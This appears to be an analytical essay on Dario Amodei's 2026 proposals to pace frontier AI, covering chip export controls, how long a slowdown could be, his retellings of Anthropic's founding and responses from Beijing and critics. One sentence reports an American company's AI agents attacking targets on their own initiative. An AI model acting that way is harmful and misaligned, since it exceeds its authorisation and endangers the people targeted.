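The last step is the largest addition to the 2024 position. The entente was supposed to outmatch its adversaries until they gave up competing, but in September Amodei wanted to seek agreements with them while the competition continued. He had told ChinaTalk in 2025 that truly convincing evidence of a threat to civilisation might persuade both governments to stop. His September proposal asked for less than that, but he had moved in the direction he said such evidence would take him.

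### How chip controls pay for a slowdown

According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei held that democracies can slow AI development only by the amount of the lead that American companies have over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, the Chinese projects could overtake them. The chip controls therefore determine how far democracies can slow down for safety. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes him asking Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on China's use of datacentres abroad.

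Amodei thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used it well. He needed the controls to get that much time. In May, Anthropic had estimated that the American lead was several months or more, and that it could be 12 to 24 months if the loopholes were closed.

The slowdown Amodei wanted was longer than the lead Anthropic thought the United States had, and about as long as the lead it hoped the country would get. If the lead is eight months and Chinese developers keep up their present pace, American companies could delay by a total of eight months before China drew level, which is less than the shortest pause Amodei thought useful. With a 24-month lead, they could delay for a year and still be a year ahead. A year's delay would use up a 12-month lead, which would be a problem because Amodei had argued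 in 2025 that China might win a contest between equals.

This is the "breathing room" argument he made to the Senate in July 2023. Then he had asked for safety tests and accepted that a slowdown might follow, but in 2026 he wanted the slowdown. He also now named China, set an explicit limit on the delay, and included other democracies and eventually China in the plan. In June he had described export controls as one of several policies that "preserve optionality", meaning that they keep choices open, and in September he said that the choice he wanted was a slowdown.

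The position still had its old weakness. Washington could adopt the chip controls and neglect the rules for its own companies, roughly as it had done since 2023.

Amodei's account of 2023 is also hard to reconcile with what he said at the time. In the September essay he wrote that slowing AI "made little sense back then", because researchers would not have known what to do with the extra time. He compared studying the dangers of such weak models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Yet he had told senators in 2023 that a substantial slowdown might be necessary. The two statements are compatible if he expected that slowdown to come only when models became dangerous, in 2025 or 2026. Even so, someone who read only the September essay would think he had changed his mind more than he had.

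### November: legislation

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into proposals for American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wanted Congress to require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. He also wanted it to set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and to pace the development of frontier models more generally.

In September, Amodei's third step was to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In November, he restated it as the United States seeking coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He thus treated denying China chips as non-negotiable. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three chip bills that Amodei supported: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

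Amodei also answered the objection that safety laws would let China win. According to Mowshowitz's summary, he replied that America had other ways to hold China back and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. This position is less strict than the limit he had set in September, though both depend on the same American lead.

He still rejected stopping or pausing AI, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable" because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also thought that AI had great benefits and that developers could build it safely. A week later Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported that Amodei would support a pause in frontier development if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China. That condition addresses his worry about authoritarian states building AI first, but it does not explain why he would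 accept a pause he had just called undesirable, unless fear of China had been his main objection.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thought the November plan relied too little on China's agreement. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. Lifland wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show Beijing that it was serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate. It should resume research only if negotiation failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

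Lifland and Amodei agree that America should not let China overtake it, and they differ mostly about how long the safety work will take. Better chip controls might provide a year or two, but if the work takes ten years, no plausible lead is long enough, and an agreement with China becomes necessary however unlikely it seems.

### Anthropic's founding, told twice

Amodei described Anthropic's origins in both the September and November essays. In September he wrote that he and his colleagues had struggled with the benefits and risks of AI since the company began. He said that not building the technology "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", that building it too fast was reckless, and that Anthropic had looked for a middle way.

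Documents from the time of Anthropic's founding do not confirm that fear of authoritarian states was among the company's motives, although the September sentence suggests it was. Anthropic's launch announcement in 2021 mentioned no states, and when an interviewer asked its founders in 2022 about races, they talked about companies. The September sentence more closely resembles the argument about abstaining in Amodei's July 2023 Senate testimony, which he linked to in the same paragraph. He may also have been describing the dilemma as he saw it in 2026, since he put that part in the present tense.

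The November version is longer and fits the early documents better. Amodei wrote that he entered AI in 2014 because he thought it could speed up medical research, but soon saw serious risks too. He concluded that the size of those risks depended on how people built the technology, so he and his co-founders started a company that would build AI carefully and put pressure on competitors to do the same. This history doesn't mention China or any other authoritarian state. He introduced authoritarian states only when he turned to the present.

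Amodei also denied that the "race to the top", Anthropic's founding idea, meant "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". This distinguishes it from the entente strategy, which does require democracies to build powerful AI first.

Neither version is strong evidence of what Amodei believed in 2021. Suppose there was a 90 per cent chance that he would write the September sentence if he had held the view since the founding, and an 80 per cent chance if he had adopted it in 2023. The second figure is high because people often read their present reasons back into earlier decisions. With these figures, the sentence would raise an even chance that he held the view in 2021 to only 53 per cent. A founder's later account is more useful when it leads to something others can check, such as an email or memo from the time, and Amodei offered nothing of that kind about China.

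Amodei also had a stake in how his account was received. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that in September Anthropic was winning the commercial race, preparing to go public, and claiming that it could compete for $30 trillion in revenue. Karpf accepted that Amodei's concern might be genuine but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Amodei's plan partly answers that objection by giving outside evaluators and governments a role, but it still left the leading company to propose the terms on which everyone would slow down.

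Commercial interest does not explain the difference between the two versions, though. Amodei published both on his own website within twelve weeks of each other, for much the same readers. If he had invented a founding motive to please Washington, he would probably have repeated it in November, when he was asking Congress for legislation.

Amodei conceded in November that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz took this to confirm the charge that Anthropic races towards superintelligence to make the race safer, and encourages others to race as well. Since the admission gives his critics a good argument, Amodei probably believes it.

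In September, Amodei announced in bold type that he had changed his mind about pace, and he explained why. He has never said anything similar about the entente strategy. Executives often hide such changes, but his openness about pace makes this omission more informative. He told ChinaTalk in 2025 that his view of China was not new, and in 2026 he wrote as though the danger from authoritarian states had always been part of the problem.

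This is some evidence against a sudden conversion in 2024. It is weaker than it might be, because a chief executive sounds responsible when he says he has become more cautious, but would invite the accusation of acting for money if he said he had become a China hawk while Chinese competitors were emerging. Amodei could also have come to his view of China gradually, with no single moment to announce.

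### Containment and cooperation

China's government responded to the September essay within two days. Stan reports that the commerce ministry saw it as "further proof" of an American pursuit of "technological hegemony in AI". *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, published the ministry's remarks. The ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as American policy, although the American government had blacklisted his company's products as a supply-chain risk six months earlier.

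*Global Times*, which is not a neutral source, also interviewed three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms policy, made the most substantial criticism. Xiang argued that Amodei admits pacing will eventually require China's cooperation, yet wants to restrict China's chips, computing power and models and openly seeks to widen the American lead. This is a real difficulty. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with China's open-source models.

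Containment and cooperation can coexist. The United States and its allies withheld advanced technology from the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War, and the two superpowers still signed agreements to limit nuclear weapons in 1972. But the two sides were roughly equal then, and neither had to accept falling further behind. Amodei wanted China to accept limits on its AI while the United States kept controls meant to increase its lead. China might still agree to measures against AI that escapes human control, because such AI would threaten its own government too, but it has much less reason to agree to a general slowdown on those terms.

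In a footnote to the November essay, Amodei applauded the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which the administration had announced in September during a state visit. American chip controls and harsh language on both sides had not prevented this cooperation. However, a hotline does not require either government to give up any capability, so it is weak evidence that they could agree to limit their models.

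Some critics worry that Amodei's language makes agreement harder. He wrote that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world", and that China could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard, a debate coach who writes about AI and education, thought Beijing could see an overwhelming American lead as "a closing window". Chinese leaders might then move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the advantage became permanent. Milder language would probably help only a little, since the ministry and Xiang objected to the policy as well as the tone, and America would still have no obvious way to bind itself to restraint.

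Bauschard also asked what it means to lead in AI. Different countries can lead in the quality of their best models, in cyberdefence, in robotics or in the number of factories that use AI. The lead that matters is a specific advantage in what one side can do to the other, such as the ability to launch a cyberattack that the victim can neither detect nor recover from. Drones also need minerals, factories and trained soldiers, which a better model does not provide.

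The question is especially awkward for the September plan, because Amodei made the permitted slowdown equal to the lead, so people must be able to measure the lead. It was perhaps several months when measured by the quality of the best models, many times larger when measured by chips, and possibly negative for factories and robots. Amodei could reply that the best model matters most because it helps to build the next one and improve everything else. That is reasonable if AI research is accelerating as he says, but the whole calculation then depends on that acceleration.

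Bauschard also accused Amodei of fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that it will obey the Chinese state. This is not quite fair, because Amodei considered both possibilities. He wrote that Chinese projects would risk producing misaligned AI and would be dangerous even if they avoided it. His claim that American companies were "carefully preventing" such risks is weaker, because he made it in an essay prompted largely by an American company's agents attacking targets on their own initiative.

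The opposite complaint was that the plan would help Beijing. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with President Trump in treating AI as a contest that somebody will win. Amodei accepts that the gap closes if America slows down and China does not. His answer is to limit the slowdown so that it ends before America's lead runs out. The limit works only if American officials can judge the lead accurately and companies can speed up again in time. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 surprised many people in Washington, so neither is certain.

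Avi Parrack of Forethought, a research organisation, gave a stronger answer in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Parrack argued that America's advantage in AI computing power, about nine times China's total, matters more than a few months' lead in research. As AI does more of the work, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments, and more AI workers in its economy and armed forces. On these figures, American companies could devote two-thirds of their computing power to safety work and still have three times China's total for everything else.

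Parrack considered several ways this could fail. China might combine all its computing power in one project while America's stayed divided among competing companies. If four American companies held equal shares, each would have only a little more than twice China's total, before setting any aside for safety. The export controls might also fail, and the advantage would then shrink while America was going slowly.

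Leavy's complaint and Amodei's limit also both assume that Chinese developers would keep up their pace if American ones slowed down. But Anthropic attributes China's progress partly to distillation. If the company is right, slower American progress would leave Chinese developers less to copy, and democracies could slow down by somewhat more than their lead without being overtaken.
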